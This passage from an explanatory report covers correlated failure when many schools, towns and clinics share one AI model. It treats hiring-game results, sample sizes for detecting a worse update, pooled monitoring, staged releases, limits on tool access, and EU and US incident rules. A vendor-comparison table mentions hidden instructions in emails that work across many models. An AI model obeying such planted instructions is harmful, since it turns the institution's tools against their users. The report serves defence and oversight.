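
Each district does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does. If the other ranks applicants itself, switching raises a district's chance of hiring someone suitable from 76% to 86.5%. If the other already uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 73.4% to 75%. So both switch, and each ends up with a 75% chance, slightly below the 76% it had when neither used the algorithm. The district that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, who is unsuitable 45% of the time. With its own ranking, it would have reassessed the two remaining applicants.

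The loss in this example is small, and *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on such losses. (This is Robert Kleinberg; Jon Kleinberg co-wrote the 2021 paper.) When each firm chooses its source of advice in its own interest, the best possible outcome is worth at most twice what the firms actually achieve, however many firms and sources there are. In the example, the ratio is 160 to 150, or about 1.07.

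The limit holds only if each source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. A biased source may not meet that condition. If the right order is only guaranteed to be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)², which is 5 when δ is 0.5. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

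These results apply to districts that compete for the same teachers, but not to note-writing apps, because one clinic's accurate note doesn't use up anything another clinic needs.

### The defence of monoculture

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) argues that the dangers are smaller than critics suppose. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper, which helped to make the case against monoculture.

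When there is a fixed number of jobs to fill, sharing a hiring algorithm doesn't increase the number of people shut out everywhere. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten go without whether or not the employers share an algorithm, though sharing can change which ten. If an employer's first choice has taken another job, it hires the next person on its list, so someone whom one firm rejects may be hired by another. Sharing also doesn't necessarily put a particular group at greater risk. A single biased algorithm could leave out a whole group, but so could an unlucky combination of different algorithms, none of them extremely biased.

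Hedden and Raghavan take the loss of independent judgement more seriously. Many separate algorithms can bring in more information than a single one of the same quality, but someone could combine their estimates into one shared algorithm. In simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, the combined algorithm picked the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan concede that combining may be impractical, since somebody would have to produce the separate estimates first.

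Hedden and Raghavan find an objection about learning the most compelling. Software that always recommends whatever currently looks best may never try an option it has underrated, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. If everyone uses the same software and the same data, nobody else tries the option either. Hedden and Raghavan prove, in a simple model, that separate groups are more likely to find the best option over a long enough period. They add that many platforms deliberately experiment and that some users ignore recommendations, both of which reduce the problem.

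#### What carries over to clinics and towns

The reply about exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs. If an employer wrongly turns down one applicant, another gets the job, but no other patient gains a correct diagnosis when software misses one patient's sepsis. Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument is weaker where nothing limits the number of winners, as with film juries that could all honour the same actor, and they leave medicine to future work.

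Sharing a diagnostic tool reduces the value of a second opinion, though it doesn't by itself increase the number of cases each clinic misses. Suppose 1,000 sick patients each visit two clinics, and each clinic's software misses 10% of cases. If the errors are independent, both clinics miss the same 10 patients. With a correlation of 0.36, they both miss 42. If they use the same software on the same information, they can both miss the same 100.

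The learning objection is stronger in medicine than in hiring. Employers can't all hire the same person, so some of them have to hire candidates whom the algorithm ranks lower. Nothing similar forces clinics to try a treatment that their shared software underrates.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to find and correct with a single algorithm, because the outcomes follow directly from one ranking. The same applies to other faults. When the Michigan researchers tested Epic's sepsis model, their results gave hundreds of hospitals a reason to check their own. If those hospitals had used a hundred different models, most of the models would probably have gone untested. One test isn't enough for every site, since the sepsis model's accuracy varied so much between hospitals, but once one hospital finds a weakness, the others at least know what to look for.

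### What a second vendor protects against

Models differ widely in some traits, as the tests of hidden instructions and of voting answers showed. For traits like these, an institution gains more by choosing the better model than by adding another.

The table distinguishes between two purchases that look alike to a buyer. It assumes the institution can switch to the second product when the first fails, which takes money and practice.

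| Failure | Second product, same model | Second product, different model |
|---|---|---|
| The product vendor goes bankrupt or its service stops | Protects | Protects |
| The model's developer has an outage or withdraws the model | Doesn't protect | Protects |
| A cloud host fails | Protects only if the second product uses another host | Protects only if the second product uses another host |
| An update makes the model worse | Doesn't protect | Protects once somebody notices |
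| Thieves steal the vendor's access keys | Keeps work going after the institution disconnects the first product | Keeps work going after the institution disconnects the first product |
| Hidden instructions in an email | Protects little | Protects partly; some attacks work on many models |
| An ordinary wrong answer | Protects little | Catches some errors, fewer if both models are highly accurate |
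| A gap in the training data that both models share | Doesn't protect | Doesn't protect |

Dividing institutions between vendors limits the damage from stolen access keys, but using two vendors at one institution can increase its risk. If half of a state's schools use one vendor and half use another, a thief who steals one vendor's keys reaches only half the schools. If a school connects both vendors' products to its email, a theft from either vendor exposes its messages. The school could avoid most of the added risk by leaving the second product disconnected until it is needed.

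A second model helps most when a failure is obvious, such as an outage, because staff know when to switch. It helps much less when both models make the same plausible mistake, and their agreement could even make a doctor less likely to check again.

Before paying for a second model as a check, an institution can test whether the two make different mistakes on its own work. A town clerk who keeps a set of questions with known answers can ask both assistants and count how many both get wrong. If each gets ten out of 100 wrong and they miss the same ten, the second would have caught none of the first one's mistakes. If they share only one mistake, the second assistant's answers would have given the clerk a reason to recheck the other nine.

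## How a shared failure can be detected and contained

The town clerk's list of 100 questions can show whether two assistants make different mistakes, but it is too short to show that one has become slightly worse. If an update raises an assistant's error rate from 1% to 2%, the clerk should expect two wrong answers instead of one, and the extra mistake could easily be chance. A small institution would need most of a year to collect enough checks to be reasonably sure, but a thousand institutions could do it in a morning if they pooled their results.

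### How many checks it takes

Suppose a clinic's note-writing app has always put a serious error into 1% of visit notes, and an update raises that to 2%. Each week a doctor compares a random sample of notes with the recordings. The clinic accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and it wants an 80% chance of noticing the rise if it has happened, which statisticians call 80% power. The test is one-sided because the clinic is looking only for an increase. The number of notes it has to check, according to NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a handbook page from the American standards agency, is

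N = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old error rate and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 1% and 2%, N is about 790. In 790 notes, the old version would make about eight serious errors and the new one about 16, and the clinic would raise the alarm at 13. At 20 notes a week, it would need about 40 weeks. The handbook also gives a correction that adds 100 notes, or another five weeks.

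If 1,000 clinics each check 20 notes a week, they check 4,000 every working day.

| Rise in error rate | Checks needed | One clinic | 1,000 clinics together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 5% | about 75 | 4 weeks | minutes |
| 1% to 2% | about 790 | 40 weeks | under 2 hours |
| 1% to 1.5% | about 2,800 | 2.7 years | under a working day |
| 1% to 1.1% | about 63,000 | 61 years | 16 working days |

One vendor could realistically serve a thousand clinics. The records vendor eClinicalWorks supports 850 of the 1,512 American community health centres, according to Healthcare Innovation's *NACHC, eClinicalWorks Partner to Advance AI at Community Health Centers*.

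The delay matters because the app keeps writing notes. If each clinic produces 100 notes a week, the update adds one bad note per clinic per week. Over 40 weeks, that is 40,000 bad notes across the 1,000 clinics, compared with about 200 if they find the problem after one working day.

A test at the 5% level would raise a false alarm on about one harmless update in 20, and clinics would soon start ignoring the alarms. A full day's 4,000 checks would allow a stricter test, which would raise a false alarm on only one harmless update in 1,000 and still have a 99% chance of catching the rise.

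These figures assume that the old rate is known to be 1%. A clinic estimating it from its own checks would need about 1,800 notes from before the update and as many from after. The pooled figures also assume that the checks are comparable. If one clinic counts a misspelt drug name as a serious error and another doesn't, a change in which clinics report can look like a change in the app. Clinics also have to send in their results promptly, because if they report once a quarter, a change can go undetected for three months.

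The clinics must also be using the same version of the model. If the vendor has updated only 50 of the 1,000, the overall error rate rises from 1% to 1.05%, and detecting that would take about 250,000 checks, or 12 weeks. If each result includes the version that wrote the note, an analyst can look at those 50 clinics separately and find the rise in four working days.

### What a monitoring pool needs

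With a common test set, a monitoring pool can check every update within hours, before any clinic has checked a note. The set is a fixed collection of recordings or questions with agreed answers, and it can include cases that one clinic rarely sees, such as a patient with a dozen allergies. It will miss any fault that its cases don't test for, and a vendor that has seen the answers could adjust its product to pass.

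The pool can test every update only if it knows when one has happened, and vendors don't always announce them. Outsiders can now detect updates cheaply. A language model chooses each word, or piece of a word, by assigning probabilities to the possible next ones. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, repeatedly sent models the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the start of the reply. These vary a little between identical requests, so the method compares averages from two periods. It then shuffles the readings between the periods many times to see how often chance would produce a difference that large.

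In tests on small open models, this method could detect a single step of extra training. Checking a model every hour would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods. The team tracked 189 model services from ten companies for more than four months and found signs of change at several companies. Fireworks, a model host, ran 14 of the services tracked, and the team found nine likely changes across them.

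Only 23% of the services on OpenRouter reveal the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes without them, using prompts that leave a model almost evenly balanced between two next words. When the model's randomness is set as low as possible, a tiny change to the model makes a prompt that used to produce both words produce only one. The researchers tried this on 131 services and found suitable prompts for most of them, usually with fewer than 1,500 requests.

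Neither method shows whether a model has got better or worse, so a detected change is a reason to run the common test set. The methods also need direct access to the model, which a clinic doesn't have through its note-writing app. A pool could buy that access if the vendor told it which model the app uses, but it would still miss changes the vendor made to the instructions it gives the model.

Error reports from staff can catch faults that nobody thought to test for, but they are a poor measure of how often a tool goes wrong because most errors go unreported. ECRI, an American patient-safety nonprofit, told TechTarget (2026) that the causes include complicated forms and fear of blame. In the example, the update adds 1,000 bad notes a week across the 1,000 clinics. If staff notice one in ten and report one in 100 of those, the pool receives one report a week. Even so, two similar and very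 odd reports from clinics with different apps could be the first clue that the apps share a model.

When a sepsis alert starts going off more often, an analyst has to work out whether the software has changed or flu season has begun. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns that there are few confirmed correct answers to check a tool against. It also describes current checks as often manual and sporadic, so patients may be harmed before doctors notice that a tool's performance has declined. Large hospitals can employ specialists for this work. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo Clinic team that has put 17 radiology algorithms into use since 2019 and now focuses more on monitoring them. A thousand small clinics could share one such team.

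To warn everyone, the pool also needs an up-to-date list of who uses which product and a phone number that somebody will answer outside working hours.

### Schemes that already exist

ECRI has run a free, confidential network for reporting problems with medical devices since 1972. In August 2026 it extended the network to AI errors, whether or not they reached a patient. Clinicians, hospitals and other health care providers can submit reports. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found. If it believes there is a hazard, it notifies the manufacturer and may publish an alert, according to ECRI's *Report A Device or Clinical AI Problem*. ECRI encourages hospitals to keep using any legally required reporting channels.

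ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) that the network had begun to receive reports about AI by November. With its August announcement, ECRI published figures from a survey of 124 people, most of them in charge of quality, safety or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure whether they had seen a wrong output, and a reporting network will miss errors that even safety managers can't recognise.

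Schabacker also announced a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to develop a way to measure how AI devices perform in hospitals over time. Such measurements could provide the error rates that voluntary reports can't. ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable.

Radiology has a registry closer to the pool in the example. Assess-AI, run by the American College of Radiology, collects AI results, details of the scan and the patient, and the text of the radiologist's report, with names removed. A language model extracts the radiologist's findings from the report, and the registry calculates how often the AI agreed with them. Each site can compare its result with national figures for the same use, such as detecting bleeding in the brain, according to the College's announcement *First Practice Parameter for Imaging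 AI* (2026). The announcement gives no example of a fault the registry has caught. The registry updates its agreement reports monthly, according to the College's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, which is quick enough to detect a gradual decline but slow for detecting a bad update.

Agreement is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. When a radiologist accepts a wrong answer from the AI, the registry counts their shared mistake as a success. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) found a possible sign of this in a British trial of a different system, *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*. They ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on old images at two National Health Service trusts. The monitoring software processed the images inside each hospital and sent only summary figures to a central dashboard. At one trust, readers accepted the AI's findings more often over the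 weeks. The researchers couldn't tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the tool or had stopped checking it carefully.

The system raised few alarms about the tools themselves. At the only trust with usable data, it found three possible shifts in one product's results and one in the other's. Some may have been chance, since the team ran many tests and neither vendor updated its product during the study. At the other trust, the software deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers collected it. A clinic that learns of a faulty update after six weeks would have the same problem if its vendor kept records for only a month. The researchers, some of whom work for Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform, call the study a test of feasibility.

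Small clinics need help using such systems. The Health AI Partnership's charity-funded Practice Network has supported four community health centres and one community hospital since 2024. Experts from larger organisations hold monthly sessions and office hours on choosing, testing and monitoring AI. The five sites are working on two note-writing apps, two tools from records vendors and one medical device. The results of an independent evaluation were not yet available when Gulamali, Kim and colleagues (2025) published *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity*. The network teaches clinics to check their own tools, which is useful preparation for pooling their error counts, but its described activities don't include pooling.

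Gulamali and colleagues want public money to extend this model and point to the federal centres that helped small practices adopt electronic records. By 2014, 89% of participating practices had adopted at least part of an electronic records system, compared with 58% of others, though practices that sought help may already have been keener to switch. The model is still demanding for a small clinic because each site is supposed to have a team covering project management, IT, data analysis, clinical leadership and senior management, although outsiders can fill some roles.

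For towns, the largest group is the GovAI Coalition. San José founded it in November 2023 with about 50 public agencies, after vendors hesitated to answer the city's questions about privacy and data use, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By April 2026 it had more than 3,000 members in over 900 agencies. *San Jose moves GovAI coalition into non-profit model* (Andrews, 2026) reports that the city council had by then voted to make it an independent nonprofit.

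The GovAI Coalition mostly collects documents. Members share contracts, policies and examples of how they use AI, and vendors fill in a standard fact sheet about their products. *A Guide to Our Deliverables* (2024) lists a plan for responding to AI incidents among the coalition's templates. The coalition's vendor registry is designed so that agencies also report which vendors' AI they have used and can review it. The registry was created to share knowledge about products, but an analyst could use the same records to work out whom to warn. The analyst could not use them to detect that an assistant had begun to give wrong answers about sheds unless agencies also sent in test results.

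Judging by their published descriptions, none of these schemes runs a common test set on every update. A pool of the coalition's members, or of a records vendor's customers, could start with one product and a few hundred test cases.

### Slowing the spread of a bad update

In a staged release, the vendor sends an update to a few customers first and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. Only the vendor can stage an update, or the model's developer if the update changes the model itself. Staging takes modest effort for a company that already has the tools, as CrowdStrike's changes after its 2024 failure showed. But the vendor has to run two versions at once, and most customers wait longer for improvements.

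Staging works well against a crash, which the first group notices immediately, but much less well against a small rise in errors. If ten clinics go first and each checks 20 notes a week, the vendor has 40 checks after one working day. The chance of at least one serious error in those 40 notes would be 33% with the old version and 55% with the new one, so the vendor would learn very little before moving on to the next group. Ten clinics would need four weeks to supply 790 checks, while 100 clinics would need two working days.

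The first group to receive an update also has to resemble the rest. If large hospitals go first because they have technical staff, the update could still fail with a rural clinic's cheap microphone. An urgent security repair may not be able to wait for every stage, so vendors need a faster route for emergencies. A faulty update can reach everyone through that route.

A vendor can keep its product on a fixed model version so that the developer's next update doesn't reach the product until the vendor has tested it. A large customer or buying group can ask for this, but the vendor decides. The vendor has to pay to test each new version, and it gets improvements later. The main danger is that a fixed version keeps its old faults, as Epic's first sepsis model did at organisations that were slow to replace it.

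A fixed version may also change, because the developer can alter the machines or software that run the model, as happened with Claude in August 2025. Customers cannot easily verify that the model is the same. Chauvin and colleagues designed their 14-cent test partly to address this problem. A vendor could run it every hour and repeat its own accuracy tests whenever the results changed.

### Limiting what a tool can reach

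A town can limit the damage from a fault or an attack by restricting what the AI tool can open, send or change. An assistant that answers questions about permits, for example, doesn't need access to staff email. The vendor has to offer these settings, and the town's IT provider usually has to choose them. These limits make the tool less convenient, since staff must do some tasks themselves or approve them one at a time.

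Limiting how fast an AI tool can make changes can help even when the tool needs to be able to edit records. Suppose an AI agent that updates property records starts entering wrong addresses at 9 a.m. and the staff notice at 11. If the agent can make only 20 changes an hour, they have at most 40 records to correct. Without a limit, it could have changed every record in the register.

These restrictions weaken over time if staff allow exceptions and never withdraw them, or if an update adds an ability that is on by default. Human approval can also protect less than it seems. Schabacker gave the example of a hospital that requires a doctor to look at each X-ray the AI has read. A brief glance meets the requirement, and the hospital doesn't know how often doctors catch a serious error. A town could measure how often its own staff catch errors by adding a few deliberate mistakes to the approval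 queue and counting how many they reject.

### Working without the tool

A second supplier lets an institution keep using AI when the first one fails, provided the two don't share the part that failed. The institution has to pay for another contract, connect the second product to its records, train staff and decide when to switch. It should also test the switch occasionally, because an unused account may have expired passwords or old settings.

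A backup can fail because many customers need it at the same moment. If 1,000 clinics have the same backup app, and its vendor has planned for 50 of them to switch on a given day, an outage at the first vendor could overload the second. A clinic should ask how many other customers rely on the same backup and whether its contract guarantees capacity.

Manual work avoids that problem and is the one precaution an institution can organise entirely by itself. A doctor can type notes, and a clerk can answer permit questions from the printed rules, though this is slower. Digital Health Insights reports that losing digital systems in hospitals means longer hours for staff and delayed care for patients, and that ECRI ranked poor preparation for such a loss second among its technology hazards for 2026.

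A manual fallback becomes less reliable if nobody practices it. New employees may never have written a visit note without the app, and the paper forms may be out of date. ECRI's *When Healthcare Systems Go Dark* recommends regular drills that include long outages and partial failures, since plans don't work if staff don't know them. For a clinic with ten employees, two half-day drills a year would take about 80 hours of staff time. The clinic could spread out those hours by having one doctor at a time work without the app for a morning. That would maintain the skill, but it wouldn't show whether the whole clinic could cope for a week.

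### Stopping the tool and correcting its work

During a gradual failure the tool still appears to work, so somebody has to decide to stop using it. Health Data Management says a hospital should decide in advance who can override the tool in a single case, who can suspend it for a whole unit, and who can declare it safe to use again. At a small clinic one person may make all three decisions, but someone else needs the authority when that person is on holiday.

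The radiologists' practice parameter also calls for stop rules, which set out beforehand when to suspend a tool. A clinic that checks 20 notes a week might stop using its app whenever it finds two or more serious errors in the same week. At the normal error rate of 1%, it would stop needlessly about once every 59 weeks. If the rate rose to 2%, the clinic would take about 17 weeks on average to stop. But if a bad update pushed the rate to 10%, it would have a 61% chance of stopping in the first week. The clinic can therefore use a simple local rule to catch large faults, but depends on the pool's warnings for small ones.

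Before restarting, the clinic needs evidence that the vendor has fixed the cause. The pool can run its common test set on the repaired version and publish the result, so clinics don't have to rely on the vendor's assurance alone.

Each clinic also has to recheck the notes that the faulty version wrote, which the vendor can list from its version records. A clinic that writes 100 notes a week would have about 20 to recheck if the pool found the fault after one working day, and 4,000 if it took 40 weeks. The app might have erased the recordings by then.

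## What law and contracts now require of vendors and institutions

A clinic can recheck notes affected by a faulty update only if someone kept the records and told the clinic about the fault. As of December 2026, European and American law generally requires vendors to tell customers when data is stolen, but seldom when a product has begun to give wrong answers. The European Union has passed rules that will change this for some products, and the first of these take effect in December 2027.

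### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act calls the company that puts an AI system on the market its "provider" and the institution that uses it a "deployer". For a town, school or clinic, the provider is usually the product vendor. The main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because of their use, such as assessing what pupils have learned, deciding who qualifies for public benefits or ranking emergency calls. Others qualify because they are part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety check before sale.

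If the rural county with three AI tools were in Europe, probably only the school's essay-feedback tool would be classed as high-risk. The town's permit assistant would only have to tell residents they were dealing with a machine. The clinic's note-writing app would be high-risk only if it qualified as a medical device, and apps that only transcribe and summarise usually don't. So the clinic's app, whose mistakes could do the most harm, might not be subject to the strictest rules.

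#### Duties of the vendor

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. The data can come from customers or other sources. This is close to pooled monitoring run by the vendor, but the article doesn't require the vendor to show customers the results.

The vendor must also report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they happened. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Article 73* allows 15 days from when the vendor learns of an incident, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". An infringement is widespread only if it harms people in several EU countries, so a fault that affected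 every school in Portugal but nobody in other countries would not qualify.

After reporting, the vendor must investigate and correct the fault. If the investigation would alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause, the vendor must inform the authorities first. National authorities pass every report to the Commission immediately, so officials there could notice that incidents in Spain and Finland involved the same product. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only violations of fundamental rights, because device law has its own procedure for reporting harm to patients.

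According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, vendors would have to report serious incidents that their systems cause only indirectly, for example through an incorrect medical analysis. But a tool that marks essays slightly worse after an update would probably not cause a serious incident at any one school.

#### Duties of the institution

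A school that uses a high-risk system must follow the vendor's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and monitor how the system works, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. The school must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them, but the vendor usually controls the logs of a hosted product. A public body must also check that the system is in an EU database and may not use it if it isn't.

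If the school has reason to think the system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the vendor and the authorities. It must report a serious incident immediately to the vendor, and then to any importer or distributor and to the authorities. If it can't reach the vendor, it takes over the vendor's reporting duties. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, the draft guidance treats a vendor as unreachable after 24 hours without an answer. In a correlated failure, a thousand schools might call the same support line at once, and each one that waited a day for a reply could become responsible for a report that only the vendor has the information to write.

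A school can also become a provider by accident. If it uses a general chatbot, which is not high-risk, to grade examinations, the school can count as the provider of a high-risk system under the Act and take on all of a provider's duties.

#### Duties of the model developer

Developers of general-purpose models must document what their models can and can't do. The European Commission's *Article 53* gives a right to this information to companies that build the models into their own products, but not to the institutions that buy those products. A clinic can therefore get it only if its vendor passes it on.

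Developers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", have further duties: they must test the models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models against theft and attack, and report serious incidents. These duties come closer than any other part of the Act to addressing correlated failure. The legal definition of systemic risk, quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that "can be propagated at scale across the value chain" and that have a significant effect because of a model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety or society. But the definition also requires that the risk be specific to the model's most advanced capabilities, which probably excludes an ordinary outage or a small rise in transcription errors.

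A voluntary code of practice fills in the details. Developers that sign it agree to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They also have to give product vendors, users and others a clear way to report incidents to the developer. A town clerk could in principle use that channel without knowing how the product vendor had modified the model, but would first have to find out which developer made it.

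Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce AI developers' duties under the EU AI Act. It can demand information, test a model, require changes and ask a developer to withdraw the model from the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions with developers and keep its formal powers in reserve.

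#### A later start for high-risk systems

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It didn't change the starting date for monitoring and incident reports, but those duties apply only to high-risk systems. Because the rules that define such systems now start later, monitoring and incident reports are in practice delayed too.

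| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model developers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on vendors' monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems that are high-risk because of their use, including in education |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in products such as medical devices |
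| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Systems on sale before the duties begin are exempt until their makers significantly change the design. Vendors can keep selling the same design, so a private clinic could buy an exempt diagnostic tool in 2029. A vendor might put off a major repair to keep the exemption. The exemption ends in 2030 for systems used by state schools and town halls, but not for those used by private clinics.

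The Omnibus also divides supervision. If one company makes both the model and the product, the Commission's AI Office usually supervises both. If a small company sells an essay tool built on another company's model, a national authority supervises the tool and the AI Office supervises the model. An investigator tracing a fault between the tool and the model would need both regulators to cooperate. The Act already required suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and technical access they would give the vendor. The Omnibus adds fines for failing to do so, which may help such an investigation.

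An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation, covers stolen personal data. A vendor must tell the institution about a breach without undue delay, and the institution must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of it.

### American federal and state rules

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act. In *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 22 studies of AI in American hospitals, along with the federal rules. They found that several agencies each supervise part of hospital AI, but none is responsible for a tool from approval through daily use. The gaps they identified include weak monitoring after sale, unclear accountability and hospitals' unequal ability to govern AI.

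#### Health care

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires clinics, and vendors that handle patient records for them, to protect patients' data, and the federal health department can fine either. The vendor has up to 60 days after discovering a breach to tell the clinic, which then has up to 60 days to tell patients. In January 2025 the department proposed also requiring vendors to tell clinics within 24 hours of activating their emergency plans, which would cover some outages as well as thefts. HIPAA does not regulate whether an AI tool's answers are correct.

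A separate rule under the Affordable Care Act gave clinics and hospitals that receive federal money until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use traits such as race, sex or age, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. The duty falls on these institutions, even though the vendor knows far more about what the tool uses. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against unintended discriminatory effects, and bias in a shared model is usually unintended.

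The rule most useful to a small hospital covers predictive tools that come with certified records software. The health department's technology office completed it in December 2023, but it may not last. Healthcare Dive reported that users must be able to see what such a tool is for, its known risks, and how its maker maintains and updates it. The software's developer has to supply this "model card", according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026). A hospital that bought its prediction software separately gets no card under this rule.

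*Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, a later proposal from the same office (ASTP/ONC), would "fully remove" the model card requirements to reduce costs for developers and health care providers. It would remove 34 of the 60 standards for certified records software and revise seven more. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the model card requirements would end on the day the final rule appears, with no transition period. Any hospital that relies on these cards should save copies and ask for the same information in its next contract.

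When an AI tool counts as a medical device, its manufacturer generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration about a death or serious injury that the tool may have caused. Hospitals have ten working days, but doctors' offices are exempt, so similar errors at small clinics may never reach the regulator.

#### Schools

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets a school give students' records to a vendor without parents' consent if the vendor does work the school would otherwise do itself and stays under the school's direct control. The school remains responsible, although a district with no technical staff can hardly control a company with thousands of customers. The law doesn't require anyone to tell parents about a breach. Its main penalty is the loss of the school's federal funding, though the Department of Education can also bar a vendor from receiving records for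 at least five years.

A second federal law, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, applies directly to companies that collect data from children under 13. The Federal Trade Commission tightened its rules in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of them. Vendors now need a written security programme and may not keep children's data indefinitely. These rules, like HIPAA, deal with data, so they don't cover a tool that gives pupils bad feedback.

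#### Reporting cyberattacks

A law Congress passed in 2022, usually called CIRCIA, requires operators of critical infrastructure to report major incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). Nobody has to comply until CISA issues its final rule. In June the agency held meetings to gather more views on its two-year-old proposal (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). It sent the final text to the White House on 1 October (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026). The White House was still reviewing it on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

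The reporting duty in CISA's 2024 proposal covered local governments with at least 50,000 residents, school districts with at least 1,000 pupils, hospitals with at least 100 beds and very small remote hospitals. Leonardtown, with 2,900 residents, would not have had to report the Kaseya attack. Institutions within the proposal's scope would have to report break-ins that came through a cloud host, a managed service provider or another supplier. CISA could therefore receive many reports about one vendor within three days and recognise the common cause. The law covers attacks, so it would not normally apply to a bad model update.

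#### State laws

States have passed their own AI laws, but most require disclosure rather than monitoring. Since January 2026, Texas has required state and local agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and health care providers to tell patients when they use AI in treatment. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. That law covers catastrophic dangers, such as help with making weapons, so an error in a visit note would fall far below its threshold.

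Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI went furthest towards the European approach, but the legislature postponed it in 2025. A vendor or town there should check the current text before relying on any summary. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which adds to the uncertainty.

### Finance: supervising the shared supplier

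Banks depend on shared suppliers too, and their regulators can supervise some of those suppliers directly. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires each bank, insurer and investment firm to keep a register of its technology contracts and give it to its national supervisor. Three European authorities combine the registers to identify suppliers that many firms share.

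The authorities assess how much damage a supplier's failure would do to financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for essential work, and how easily they could replace it. A supplier that meets the test has six weeks to respond before the authorities designate it as critical. The first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models.

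One authority becomes the supplier's lead overseer, and the supplier pays for the supervision. The overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. If the supplier refuses to cooperate with an inspection or a request for information, the overseer can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover a day for up to six months. The overseer can't force a supplier to follow a recommendation. As a last resort, national supervisors can order banks to stop using the service, but this is hard to do if there is no good replacement.

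In Britain, the Treasury can designate a supplier a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Once it does, the financial regulators can set resilience rules for the supplier and require it to report incidents. Their rules took effect in January 2025, but a year later the Treasury had not designated any company, and a parliamentary committee complained about this.

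#### Whether anything similar covers schools, towns and clinics

Neither regime covers a supplier because of its importance to schools, towns or clinics. A company that serves every school in a country but no banks would be outside both. Schools, towns and clinics might still benefit indirectly if financial supervisors make a cloud host more reliable, since they use the same data centres.

The EU's general cybersecurity law, the NIS2 directive, applies to medium-sized and large health care providers and managed service providers, among others. Member states can choose whether to include local government and schools. The directive sets duties for each organisation separately, so it does not replace DORA's central list of shared suppliers.

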